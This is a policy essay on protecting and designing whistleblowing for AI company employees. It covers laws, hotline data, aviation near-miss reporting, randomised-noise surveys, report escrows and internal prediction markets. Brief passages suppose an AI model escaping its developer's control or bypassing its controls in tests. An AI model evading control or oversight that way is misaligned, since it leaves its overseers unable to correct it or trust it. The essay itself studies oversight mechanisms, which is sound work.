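California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, protects "covered employees," whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

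The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough to make a report, and update them monthly on any investigation. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly promise those monthly updates.

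According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, SB 53 covers fewer workers, and sets a higher bar for what they may disclose, than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. An older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, partly fills the gap. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) notes that it protects employees who report a violation of any law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports a breach should be protected by the older law.

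The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law they learned about through work. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. A reasonable suspicion is enough, but the breach must have happened or be very likely to happen. The directive covers contractors, job applicants, suppliers and former employees as well as current staff. According to Koch, it would begin to cover breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

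In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool through which insiders can report to the office securely and anonymously. The directive, not the tool, protects them from retaliation. It protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It would protect people who tell Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss about what they reasonably believe is an AI-related violation of federal law, a security flaw that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial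 and specific danger." Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, doesn't cover those who report only inside their company. An AI employee who first reports internally, as company policies encourage, could therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

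Even a perfect law against dismissal would leave many concerns unvoiced. In the worked example, the fear of being fired raised the engineer's threshold for speaking from 25% to 40%. Full compensation for dismissal would lower it only to 25%, because the engineer would still lose 10 in goodwill and assignments if the concern proved unfounded, and courts rarely compensate that kind of loss. A concern with a 10% chance of being right would still fall well below the threshold.

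### Testing three concerns

An employee might worry that a team has skipped a test the company's safety framework requires, think a project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, or, like the engineer, no longer believe what an executive says. The table shows when each set of rules would protect an employee who reported any of these concerns to a permitted recipient.

| Rules | Skipped safety test | 10% fear of catastrophe | Distrust of an executive |
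|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Yes | Yes, but without a formal investigation | If a breach of law or policy seems possible |
| Anthropic's published policy | Yes | Only if it points to a breach of the framework | Only if it points to a breach of the framework |
| California law | Yes | If the danger is specific and substantial | If the executive may have broken a law, including SB 53's ban on false safety statements |
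| EU directive | If it breaches the AI Act | Only if it points to a breach of the AI Act | Only if it points to a breach of EU law |
| Proposed US act | If it violates federal law or ignores a serious danger | If the company fails to respond to a specific and substantial danger | Only if it reveals one of the problems the act covers |

The skipped test is the easiest to report, because the employee can compare what the company promised with what it did. But the company writes the promise, and if it promises only "appropriate" testing, it is hard to show that it broke its word. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria covering how they identify, analyze, treat and govern risks. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the companies generally set no numerical limits on the risk they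 would accept.

A company can also change its promises. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. An employee who objected to such a change might be right about the danger but have no breach to report.

The 10% fear is harder to classify. SB 53 sets no minimum probability, and a person can be certain that a danger exists while thinking that harm probably won't follow. An engineer who has seen a model bypass its controls in one test out of ten has found a specific danger. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, as Hubinger has, may be describing a far larger danger, but the estimate doesn't identify which company's activity creates it. The word "specific" therefore probably excludes more of these concerns than "substantial"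 does.

Legal protection also depends on the kind of catastrophe an employee warns about. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that laws framed around public health might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover others, such as AI that is dangerously persuasive. OpenAI's policy covers any worry about harm to society, so here it gives employees a wider right to speak than the law does, but they might have no legal remedy if OpenAI broke its promise.

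A report that an executive can't be trusted has the least protection. Of the engineer's three incidents, promising the same computers to two teams was almost certainly lawful, and the false statement about the contract probably was too. Telling a customer that a security review was complete when it wasn't might violate consumer or fraud law, so California law could protect a report of it. The engineer could report that one incident with some confidence, but is mainly concerned about the pattern across all three.

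An executive's dishonesty is easier to report when it concerns safety. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Murati has sworn that Altman falsely said the lawyers had waived a safety review. If an executive did that now, and the company's framework required the review, an employee could report a suspected breach of the framework without having to prove anything about the executive's character.

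In practice, protection depends partly on how an employee words the concern. Koch described a person at Google who raised concerns about research misconduct, lost their job and eventually reached a settlement. Koch believes the person's use of the word "fraud" in emails helped, because it showed reasonable cause to suspect a crime. Few people would know to do that without a lawyer. AIWI advises insiders to talk to an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally.

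### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to limit what employees can disclose. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced its revised policy that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. It gave the technology's implications for national security as the reason for the ban. Transformer says executives fear that staff would use whistleblowing as an excuse to release such secrets, or that their companies would become unmanageable. An employee who publishes test results to prove that a model is dangerous may also show competitors how to build it or criminals how to misuse it.

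These are much stronger reasons not to tell the public than not to tell a regulator, who can examine a secret without publishing it. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But the immunity does not cover reporting a danger that breaks no law, and regulators need enough expertise to understand what they receive.

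Secrecy about the reporting systems themselves is harder to defend. AIWI argues that whistleblowing policies describe procedures and contain no trade secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs without apparent harm. Publishing statistics requires a little more care, because a company with only two reports a year could expose the people who made them. It could reduce that risk by combining figures from several years. Koch nonetheless told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

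AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for employees who can't tell whether a concern is serious. An employee anonymously asks a question without revealing confidential information, and AIWI helps find independent experts who can answer it. This lets the employee get advice without breaking a contract or alerting a manager. The service works best for general questions, such as whether a certain kind of test result is alarming. If the answer depends on details of an unreleased model, the expert can't give a reliable opinion because the employee must leave those details out.

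## Anonymous and confidential reporting: records and field experiments

AI companies don't publish what happens to the reports they receive, so the best evidence on whether reporting channels work comes from corporate hotlines, aviation, and clothing factories in Bangladesh.

### Two million hotline reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines, and covered 2004 to 2017, according to Welch's account in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*.

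Companies whose hotlines received more reports had 6.9% fewer pending material lawsuits over the next three years, according to JD Supra. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* adds that companies also had fewer lawsuits where reports contained more information and managers followed them up more often.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a large number of reports shows that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not that the company has more of them. The number of reports depends on both how many problems a company has and what share of them employees report. A company with 20 problems whose employees report half of them receives ten reports. A company with 50 problems whose employees report a tenth of them receives only five, leaving 45 unreported. A hotline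 that receives no reports is therefore weak evidence that an AI company has few problems.

These correlations don't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Fair and competent managers might both encourage employees to report and give them less to sue about, in which case lawsuits would have been just as rare without the hotline. NAVEX also benefits if people believe that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Soltes observes in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that little is known about how well hotlines work beyond anecdotes of success and failure.

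Stubben and Welch mention reports of theft, harassment and financial manipulation, events that someone can describe and an investigator can check. Their data are therefore weak evidence about what a hotline would do for an engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

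The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds.

The system is confidential rather than anonymous. A pilot, controller or mechanic writes a name and phone number on a strip attached to the report, so that NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then return the strip without keeping a copy and remove anything else that could identify the people involved. After that, NASA can't reveal who wrote the report even if someone demands to know.

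Reporting can also spare pilots a penalty. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it waives the penalty as long as the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

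A pilot can file a report without proving, or even believing, that anyone was at fault. "I nearly turned onto the wrong runway because the signs confused me" is a complete report. This suits people who feel they need proof before speaking up, as many of those Detert and Edmondson studied did. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Those reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to send in, and the waiver gives them a special reason to report their own rule-breaking. We also can't tell how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons. NASA can warn the FAA and airlines about a hazard but can't order them to fix it.

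An AI engineer could use a similar system to report that a monitor had been off overnight, without saying whose fault it was. The system would be much less useful to an engineer who no longer believes an executive. When analysts remove every name, they can still notice that ten crews have misread the same chart, but they have no way to link ten reports of lying to the same executive.

### Hiding complaints among random ones

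A promise of confidentiality protects people only if everyone who handles the reports keeps it. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a way to protect people even if their answers leak. They worked with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 employees, and their interviewers phoned workers employed at two of its plants outside working hours. They interviewed 2,245 of the 3,578 workers they tried to recruit, and couldn't reach most of the others because their phone numbers were outdated. About four in five of those interviewed were women, while more than 90% of the managers were men.

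Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year, and read out examples of each. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly. For the others, the system kept every "yes" but changed one "no" in five to "yes," which the interviewers explained before asking. Anyone who later saw a "yes" next to one of these workers' names could not tell whether the worker had said it or the system had changed the answer. The researchers call this "hard garbling."

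Far more workers reported harassment when they had this protection:

| Harassment by a supervisor | Reported through the company's own channels | Reported when asked directly | Reported with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The first column is an estimate based on workers who reported harassment when asked directly and then said whether they had also told the company. If the last column is right, the company's channels had picked up 17% to 27% of the cases.

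The researchers' headline results are that reporting rose by 45% for threats, 290% for physical harassment and 271% for sexual harassment, compared with the most basic version of the survey. The two harassment percentages are fragile because only six or seven of the roughly 400 workers who took the basic version reported each kind. The increases in percentage points are a better guide, at between four and five points for all three.

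The last column of the table already corrects for the noise, which is possible because the researchers know how much they added. If t is the share of workers who answered "yes," the share of records that say "yes" is

R = t + 0.2(1 − t)

and therefore

t = (R − 0.2)/0.8

If 24% of recorded answers are "yes," the true share is (24 − 20)/80 = 5%. Out of 100 workers, five answered "yes" and 19 of the other 95 (20%) had their "no" changed to "yes." A supervisor who found a worker's recorded "yes" and blamed that worker for complaining would have only a 21% chance (5 in 24) of being right.

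The experiment also tested two simpler measures. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and some didn't ask for the worker's team or the supervisor's name. Neither had a clear effect on reporting across the three kinds of harassment. Designers of anonymous surveys often rely on leaving out identifying questions, and the second result suggests that this may not be enough to increase reporting.

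In an older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, the person answering adds the noise. Workers might privately roll a die, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answer truthfully. But a frightened worker who rolls a 1 can still say "no," and later research found that people often do. If everyone who rolls a 1 or 2 does this, only truthful "yes" answers remain, and each one exposes the person who gave it. When the system adds the noise instead, it records some answers as "yes" even if workers are too frightened to say it, but workers have to trust that the system does what the interviewer promised.

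### Was it really the noise?

The workers may have responded to the reassurance instead of the noise, because the interviewers told only the noisy groups that the system made it "safe to report an issue." Most workers seem to have understood the method, though. Only about 9% got either of two comprehension questions wrong, and the increases remained when the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no." The interviewers also asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the reassurance had simply made workers more trusting, those in the noisy groups should have been more likely to say "yes" to this, but they weren't.

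A follow-up study should give a better answer. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, write that they have already repeated the main result in two other surveys. They planned to interview 5,377 more workers, give them all assurances as similar as possible, and compare changing 20% of "no" answers with changing 1%. If 20% works better, workers are responding to the amount of protection. If the two work equally well, the result is harder to interpret, because workers may value any chance to deny a complaint.

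Some of the extra reports could also be false, for example if workers hoping for promotion used the protection to damage a supervisor. But workers usually needed at least eight years of schooling to become supervisors, and the noise had no consistently larger effect on workers with that much schooling. For a more direct test, the researchers ask in the follow-up whether an accident at the factory has killed anyone, and they can compare the answers with newspaper reports.

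### When acting on a report exposes its author

The clothing company's senior managers received only overall figures, so no supervisor faced an investigation because of one worker's answer. When a company investigates individual managers, noise in the records is not enough to protect workers who report, because the investigation itself suggests that somebody reported the manager.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyze this problem as a game. A manager who may be misbehaving threatens to punish an employee if head office intervenes. If head office intervenes only after complaints, any intervention proves that the employee complained, so the threat is very effective. If it frightens the employee into staying quiet, the manager never has to carry it out. The later version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, says that organizations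 that are "too responsive to information" shut down communication.

Head office therefore has to intervene sometimes where nobody has complained. Suppose that employees complain in one team out of ten, and that head office inspects 40% of the teams with a complaint and 10% of the others. Out of 100 teams, it inspects four with a complaint and nine without. A manager whose team is inspected can be only 31% sure that someone complained.

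Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise organizations to get people to complain first, then increase enforcement without making each intervention a stronger sign that someone complained. In the example, head office could double its inspection rates to 80% for teams with a complaint and 20% for teams without one, and the manager would still be only 31% sure that someone had complained. If it doubled only the rate for teams with a complaint, the manager would be 47% sure. Head office could even inspect every team with a complaint, as it would have to if the complaint concerned a dangerous AI model, and keep the manager at 31% by also inspecting a quarter of the other teams. The drawback is that it would have to carry out many inspections without a complaint.

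The factory experiment tested only the first step, getting people to complain. Nobody yet knows whether workers would be as open if supervisors faced real consequences. Dismissing someone over a "yes" that has a 21% chance of being real would be indefensible. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses to noisy reports, such as sending a manager to a training course or doing a more thorough annual review.

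### Waiting for a second report

Random noise helps people who fear exposure, but an employee may also fear being the only one to complain. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed "information escrows" for people in this position. As Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres (2025) describe the idea, a trusted intermediary holds each report until a set number of people have reported the same misconduct, then acts on it. The nonprofit Callisto offers people at American universities an escrow for reports of sexual harassment and assault, holding each report until a second person names the same perpetrator.

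In an escrow, a report takes effect only when a second person files one too, so nobody has to go first. Two people who would each speak only if the other did can therefore both report. It is also harder to retaliate against two accusers, and colleagues are less likely to dismiss the complaint as one person's grudge.

An escrow can also make weak evidence strong enough to report. In the earlier example, a single clue was too weak for anyone to speak up alone, but two matching clues make trouble 17% likely, above the 14% needed for two people to speak up if they share the blame for a false alarm.

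An escrow's main weakness is that a second report may never come. Among the garment workers, if one person in a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that a teammate also did was only 8%. It was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. The researchers concluded that requiring several victims to come forward would miss most cases.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. These figures come from an average of seven workers per team, but the average team had 53. If 7.7% of all workers had suffered sexual harassment, a team of that size would contain about four victims. But if each of the four had a 20% chance of filing a report in an escrow, there would be a 59% chance of at least one report and only an 18% chance of at least two.

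The number of reports an escrow releases also depends on what counts as a match. In an earlier draft, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) counted all three kinds of harassment together and found that 57% of the teams with at least one person reporting had at least two. An escrow that matches reports by the person accused will therefore release more of them than one that also requires the same offense. An AI company's escrow would need the broader rule to connect an engineer's complaint about a security review with a lawyer's complaint about a contract.

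A broad rule also produces more false matches, especially about people with many colleagues. Suppose each colleague of an innocent person has an independent 2% chance of filing a mistaken or malicious report. The chance that at least two colleagues file one is 60% for an executive who works with 100 people and 0.6% for a manager who works with six. Requiring two reports is too lenient for the executive and may be too strict for the manager. The intermediary could require more reports about people with more colleagues, but someone would have to decide how many.

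Wrongdoers may also adapt. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models courts that add up several accusations to decide whether a defendant has committed at least one offense. In the model, if conviction brings severe punishment, the accusations become almost uninformative and offenses remain frequent. This is partly because offenders change their behavior so that when one witness has seen an offense, another is less likely to have seen one. The model is about courts, but an executive who knew about an escrow would have a similar reason to mislead each colleague only once, or to mislead only one colleague.

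Delay is a more serious problem for safety. If there is a 10% chance each month that a second person will report, the first report waits ten months on average. That might be acceptable for a pattern of small lies, which took seven months to form in the engineer's case, but it would be reckless to hold a report that someone had switched off the monitor on a powerful model. An escrow for employees of AI organizations should let them mark a report as urgent so that the intermediary passes it on at once.

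Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres are running what may be the first rigorous trial of an escrow, using a helpline for Bangladeshi garment workers. They trained workers at 167 factories to use the helpline. The escrow counts reports of the same problem on the same factory floor at 53 factories, and with the same manager at 52. The other 62 have no escrow. Workers at all the factories can still report alone. When the researchers described the trial in March 2025, they were still collecting data and gave no results for the escrow.

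After workers learned about the helpline, calls about less urgent problems, including verbal abuse, rose by 44%, but calls about urgent ones, including physical and sexual harassment, did not rise. Before the trial, workers at each factory had made about one urgent call every six years. Telling AI employees about reporting channels that many of them don't know exist might likewise bring in more everyday complaints but not more of the most serious ones.

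### A safety team of six

Anonymity is hardest to preserve in small groups, which hold much of the most important knowledge at an AI company. Suppose six people test a company's new models, and one of them anonymously reports that their manager switched off a monitor during a test.

If all six knew about the monitor, the manager has a one-in-six chance of guessing who reported it. If only two knew, the chance is one in two, however well the hotline hides names. Managers also use what they know about each person. If one of the six objected in a meeting, and the manager thinks that person is ten times as likely to have reported as each of the others, the manager can be 67% sure the objector made the report. The objector is then a suspect even if someone else reported, which gives people a reason not to object openly.

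The reporter could leave out the details. Hundreds of people could have written "Someone switched off a monitor this year", but an investigator wouldn't know where to look. Some hotlines let investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages, which makes follow-up easier, although each answer about dates or equipment narrows the list of possible reporters.

Adding random noise to the answers helps little in a group this small. If a reviewer surveyed the six and changed each "no" to "yes" with a 20% chance, there would be a 74% chance of at least one recorded "yes" even if nobody had complained. Exactly one recorded "yes" would be slightly more likely if nobody had complained (39%) than if one person had (33%). The reviewer would learn something useful only from zero recorded "yes" answers, which would show that nobody had complained, or from several.

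A confidential recipient outside the company could do better. The recipient could call the reporter, ask which monitor was involved and when, and look for a way to check the report without pointing to anyone. For instance, the recipient could ask every team for its monitoring logs from the past three months. The manager would learn little from the request because other teams would have received it too. The reporter would have to trust the recipient, but wouldn't have to rely on the manager failing to guess who made the report.

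A confidential recipient can also deal with malice more easily. Someone who reports a rival anonymously risks little by lying, and the investigator can't ask what else the reporter has against the rival. A recipient who knows the reporter's name can ask about motives and notice repeated false accusations. Anonymous reports still have value despite the risk of malice. A company can check monitoring logs no matter who suggests it, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that unverifiable reports can still be used to put bounds on how much misconduct there is, even if some people lie.

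Anonymity is therefore most useful when many people could have known a fact and the company can check it without the reporter's help. Confidentiality is better for a fact that only a few people know or a concern that needs explaining. The engineer's distrust of an executive needs explaining because an investigator who received only an anonymous note reading "don't believe this person" would have nothing to check.

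### Asking the staff during an outside review

Outside reviewers can ask employees about problems instead of waiting for them to come forward, and employees sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't mentioned to senior managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that independent firms check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

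Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to censor themselves. Besides fearing retaliation or doubting that speaking up will help, employees may worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or want to protect their own pay if it depends on releasing a model or on the company's value. If reviewers read internal messages, people may move sensitive conversations to channels reviewers can't see. The paper recommends anonymous reporting systems or surveys, and private interviews in which employees have good reason to believe they will stay anonymous. It also suggests telling employees exactly what their confidentiality agreements allow them to say.

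The method from the garment factories would suit such a survey, because a whole research department is large enough for the noise to average out. Suppose a reviewer asks 300 employees whether they have seen the company skip a required safety test in the past year, and 15 of them (5%) have and are willing to say so. If each "no" had an independent 20% chance of being recorded as a "yes," the estimate would typically be off by about eight people. The reviewer can reduce this error to about two people by choosing exactly 60 of the 300 employees in advance and recording "yes" for them whatever they answer. Boudreau and colleagues used a version of this method. Fixing the number in advance gives slightly less protection, because anyone who learned how many of a small team's answers were fixed could work out how many of its recorded complaints were real.

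The survey couldn't show whether the 15 employees had seen 15 skipped tests or all seen the same one, so the reviewer would have to find out in confidential interviews. The survey would also miss any danger that the reviewer hadn't thought to ask about. It would help to ask more broadly whether employees have a serious safety concern that they haven't told anyone with the power to act. A company could use the answers to estimate how many concerns are going unvoiced, which it can't do from hotline records.

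## Prediction markets inside companies

A prediction market lets employees signal a concern by trading, without having to describe it as they would to a hotline or an outside reviewer. For example, someone who suspects false safety statements can buy a contract that pays out if an outside audit finds one by December. The purchase raises the contract's price, and the buyer doesn't have to offer proof or a solution. This should suit an engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster but can't fully explain why.

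Lawyers and economists have long hoped that companies would use markets this way. Henderson and Abramowicz (2007), in *Prediction Markets for Corporate Governance*, considered prediction markets as a tool for overseeing companies. In their abstract, which Klein (2006) quotes in *Prediction Markets and Corporate Governance*, they argue that markets can encourage the people who monitor a company to tell the truth and can let insiders profit from what they know.

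### What a 10% estimate earns

A company may have too few traders for buyers and sellers to find each other. The economist Robin Hanson solved this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007), the program follows a formula. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ ends up with

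b ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens, and

b ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't.

The company chooses b, the liquidity parameter, which sets the size of the stakes. Suppose that b is 100 and a contract on a disaster within a year stands at 2%. An engineer who moves it to 10% gains about 161 points if the disaster happens and loses about 8.5 if it doesn't. If the engineer's 10% is right, the average gain is

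0.1 × 161 − 0.9 × 8.5 ≈ 8 points.

No other move would do better. Stopping at 5% would earn 6.4 points on average, and exaggerating to 20% would earn 4.8. People therefore do best by giving their honest estimate, at least if they care only about points. This holds even if only one person trades, because the market then simply scores that person's estimate, as Hanson explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003).

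Trading can also pool evidence without employees having to tell each other anything. In the earlier example, trouble exists in 5% of comparable cases and five employees each hold a clue that doubles the odds. If they trade one after another, and each adds their own clue to what the price already reflects, the price rises from 5% to 9.5%, 17%, 30%, 46% and finally 63%. But that price would be far too high if all five clues came from the same rumour.

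A price doesn't show why people traded. This helps protect traders, but a board that sees the disaster contract jump to 10% doesn't know whether to check the monitoring logs or question an executive. The company could run a separate contract for each system or team, but narrower questions make it easier to guess who traded.

### Sales, deadlines and optimistic staff

The best evidence on how well staff forecast comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company not named in the published paper. Traders at all three improved on experts' forecasts, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%.

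According to an earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz 2013), Google let all its employees trade, and 1,465 did between 2005 and 2007. Its markets focused on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, although a third were on fun topics meant to attract traders. Ford had 902 traders in 2010, and the third company had 57, all hand-picked. The prizes were small. Google spent $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Ford offered a few $100 gift certificates, and the third company offered only recognition.

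Ford's comparison is the most demanding, because its experts forecast weekly car sales for a living and the company planned production around their figures. The 25% improvement at Ford is based on 78 forecasts, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. At Google, the traders' error on demand for its products was 27% lower than the experts', which is a much clearer result statistically. But Google's experts were employees the organizers had asked to help write the contracts, and they may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecasters. At the third company, the improvement was 8% to 9%.

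Google's traders were too optimistic, overpricing good outcomes by about 10 percentage points, and by about 24 points in markets on whether a project would finish on time. The larger error could make a 30% chance of delay look like 6%. The bias was strongest in markets on events that employees could most directly control, where they were also most likely to have inside knowledge.

A project's team members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. They may have been overconfident, or may have wanted management to think well of the project. Experienced engineers at headquarters bet against the optimists and earned more. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and the worst ones dropped out. A company that opened a market on safety should expect the first prices to understate the risk, and would need enough traders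 from outside the team to correct them.

Hewlett-Packard's markets were much smaller. Chen and Plott ran twelve between 1996 and 1999, each with 7 to 26 active traders, and reported the results in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002). Eleven were about product sales and one was about the size of a bonus. The markets were open for a week, at lunchtime and outside working hours, because managers didn't want them to distract people. Eight of the markets had an official forecast for comparison, and the market's forecast was closer to the outcome in six of them. In all eight, the prices correctly indicated whether the official forecast was too high or too low.

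The gains in accuracy were modest. Chen and Plott found that the official forecasts were off by 22% on average and the market forecasts by 20%. For one product, the company forecast sales of 1,838 units and the traders forecast about 1,794, but only 1,152 sold. Traders can only combine what they know, and apparently none of them knew sales would be so low. The comparison may understate the traders' contribution, since Chen and Plott heard that the company had sometimes used the market when preparing its official forecast.

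An experiment at Siemens, which Gerhard Ortner described in 1998, is closer to an early warning. The company's planning tools suggested that a software project could meet its deadline, while the internal market indicated that it would definitely be late. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) lists this as a case in which a market predicted deadlines better than other methods. One well-known success can't show how often such markets raise false alarms.

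Sales and deadlines suit prediction markets because everyone learns the outcome within months and traders get many chances to improve. None of these results shows how well employees would forecast a catastrophe, or whether they would bet that an executive was lying.

### Why companies gave them up

Yagudin and colleagues wrote their review for Upstart, a lending company that was considering forecasting methods, and advised against an internal market. They listed more than twenty large companies that had tried one, including Microsoft, Intel and Boeing, and found that most had used it only briefly. They were much more confident that such markets fail to catch on than they were about why.

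Some markets depended on a few enthusiasts. Hewlett-Packard's seem to have ended with its collaboration with academics at Caltech, and Google's first market lapsed after its main advocates left. Good questions also take time to write, because they have to be precise enough to settle, interesting enough to attract traders, and relevant to a decision managers haven't made yet. The benefits are harder to see than the hours employees spend trading, and a company might not notice if its decisions became 20% better.

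Managers can also dislike a market's forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers had shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with projects. One of the projects became a notorious failure, which they were not free to name. The managers may have wanted to hide the problems, or they may already have known about them and seen no benefit in discouraging everyone else. Another possible reason is that a forecast of failure at a listed company may be inside information, which the company would have to disclose or stop its employees from trading on.

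An unwelcome price in Google's prediction market once prompted the company to act. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. At a company meeting, an executive joked about being outraged by the "lack of brown-nosing" and said that the company had looked into the problem and changed its plans. It made the hire that quarter. This is only an anecdote, and the goal was already public within the company, so betting against it didn't reveal a secret. But the traders got a response without any of them having to tell an executive that the search was going badly.

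### Betting on a rare disaster

The engineer's average gain of 8 points is about what a trader can expect from correctly moving a contract on an ordinary question from 50% to 70%. But that trader wins seven times out of ten, and the engineer only once in ten. If the company publishes a ranking of its traders each quarter, an employee who correctly estimates the chances of several rare dangers will probably spend most of the time near the bottom. The same problem already discourages people from giving 10% warnings in person.

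The engineer also has to wait for a disaster to be paid, and a disaster might bankrupt the company or give everyone more urgent things to think about. Let c be the chance that the prize still gets paid and matters to the engineer. The best price for the engineer to choose is then no longer 10% but

0.1c / (0.1c + 0.9).

If c is 50%, that is about 5%. If c is 10%, it is about 1%. This is below the starting price, so an engineer who thinks the company is underestimating the danger would profit by betting against a disaster. For human extinction, c is zero, and people who trade for the prize could not produce a sensible price.

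Traders can also suppress a warning, usually without losing points. An executive who pushes the contract from 10% back down to 2% gains 8.5 points if nothing happens and loses 161 if the disaster occurs. If the true chance is 10%, this trade loses points on average but gains them nine times out of ten, and the executive may care more about a reassuring price than about points. In theory, a false price attracts better-informed traders who can profit from correcting it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite one laboratory experiment in which manipulators didn't reduce accuracy, and another in which their effect depended on how traders' information overlapped. A company that lets only six people trade on a secret project may have nobody available to correct the price.

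A small group makes trading less anonymous as well. Hewlett-Packard identified traders by number instead of name, but everyone could see the number attached to each trade and follow it through the market. Like a hotline, a market can't conceal the identity of someone who acts on a fact that only two people know, and a jump in the price also shows when they acted. Large groups would hide the trader better, but companies can't show their most sensitive projects to large groups. Google's markets covered just over 60% of its quarterly goals, partly because the company wanted to keep some projects secret. It also avoided questions about the advertising revenue that mattered most to its share price. Hal Varian, its chief economist, said in an interview quoted in *Mantic Monday* that the questions managers most wanted answered were so sensitive that anyone who saw the price would become an insider.

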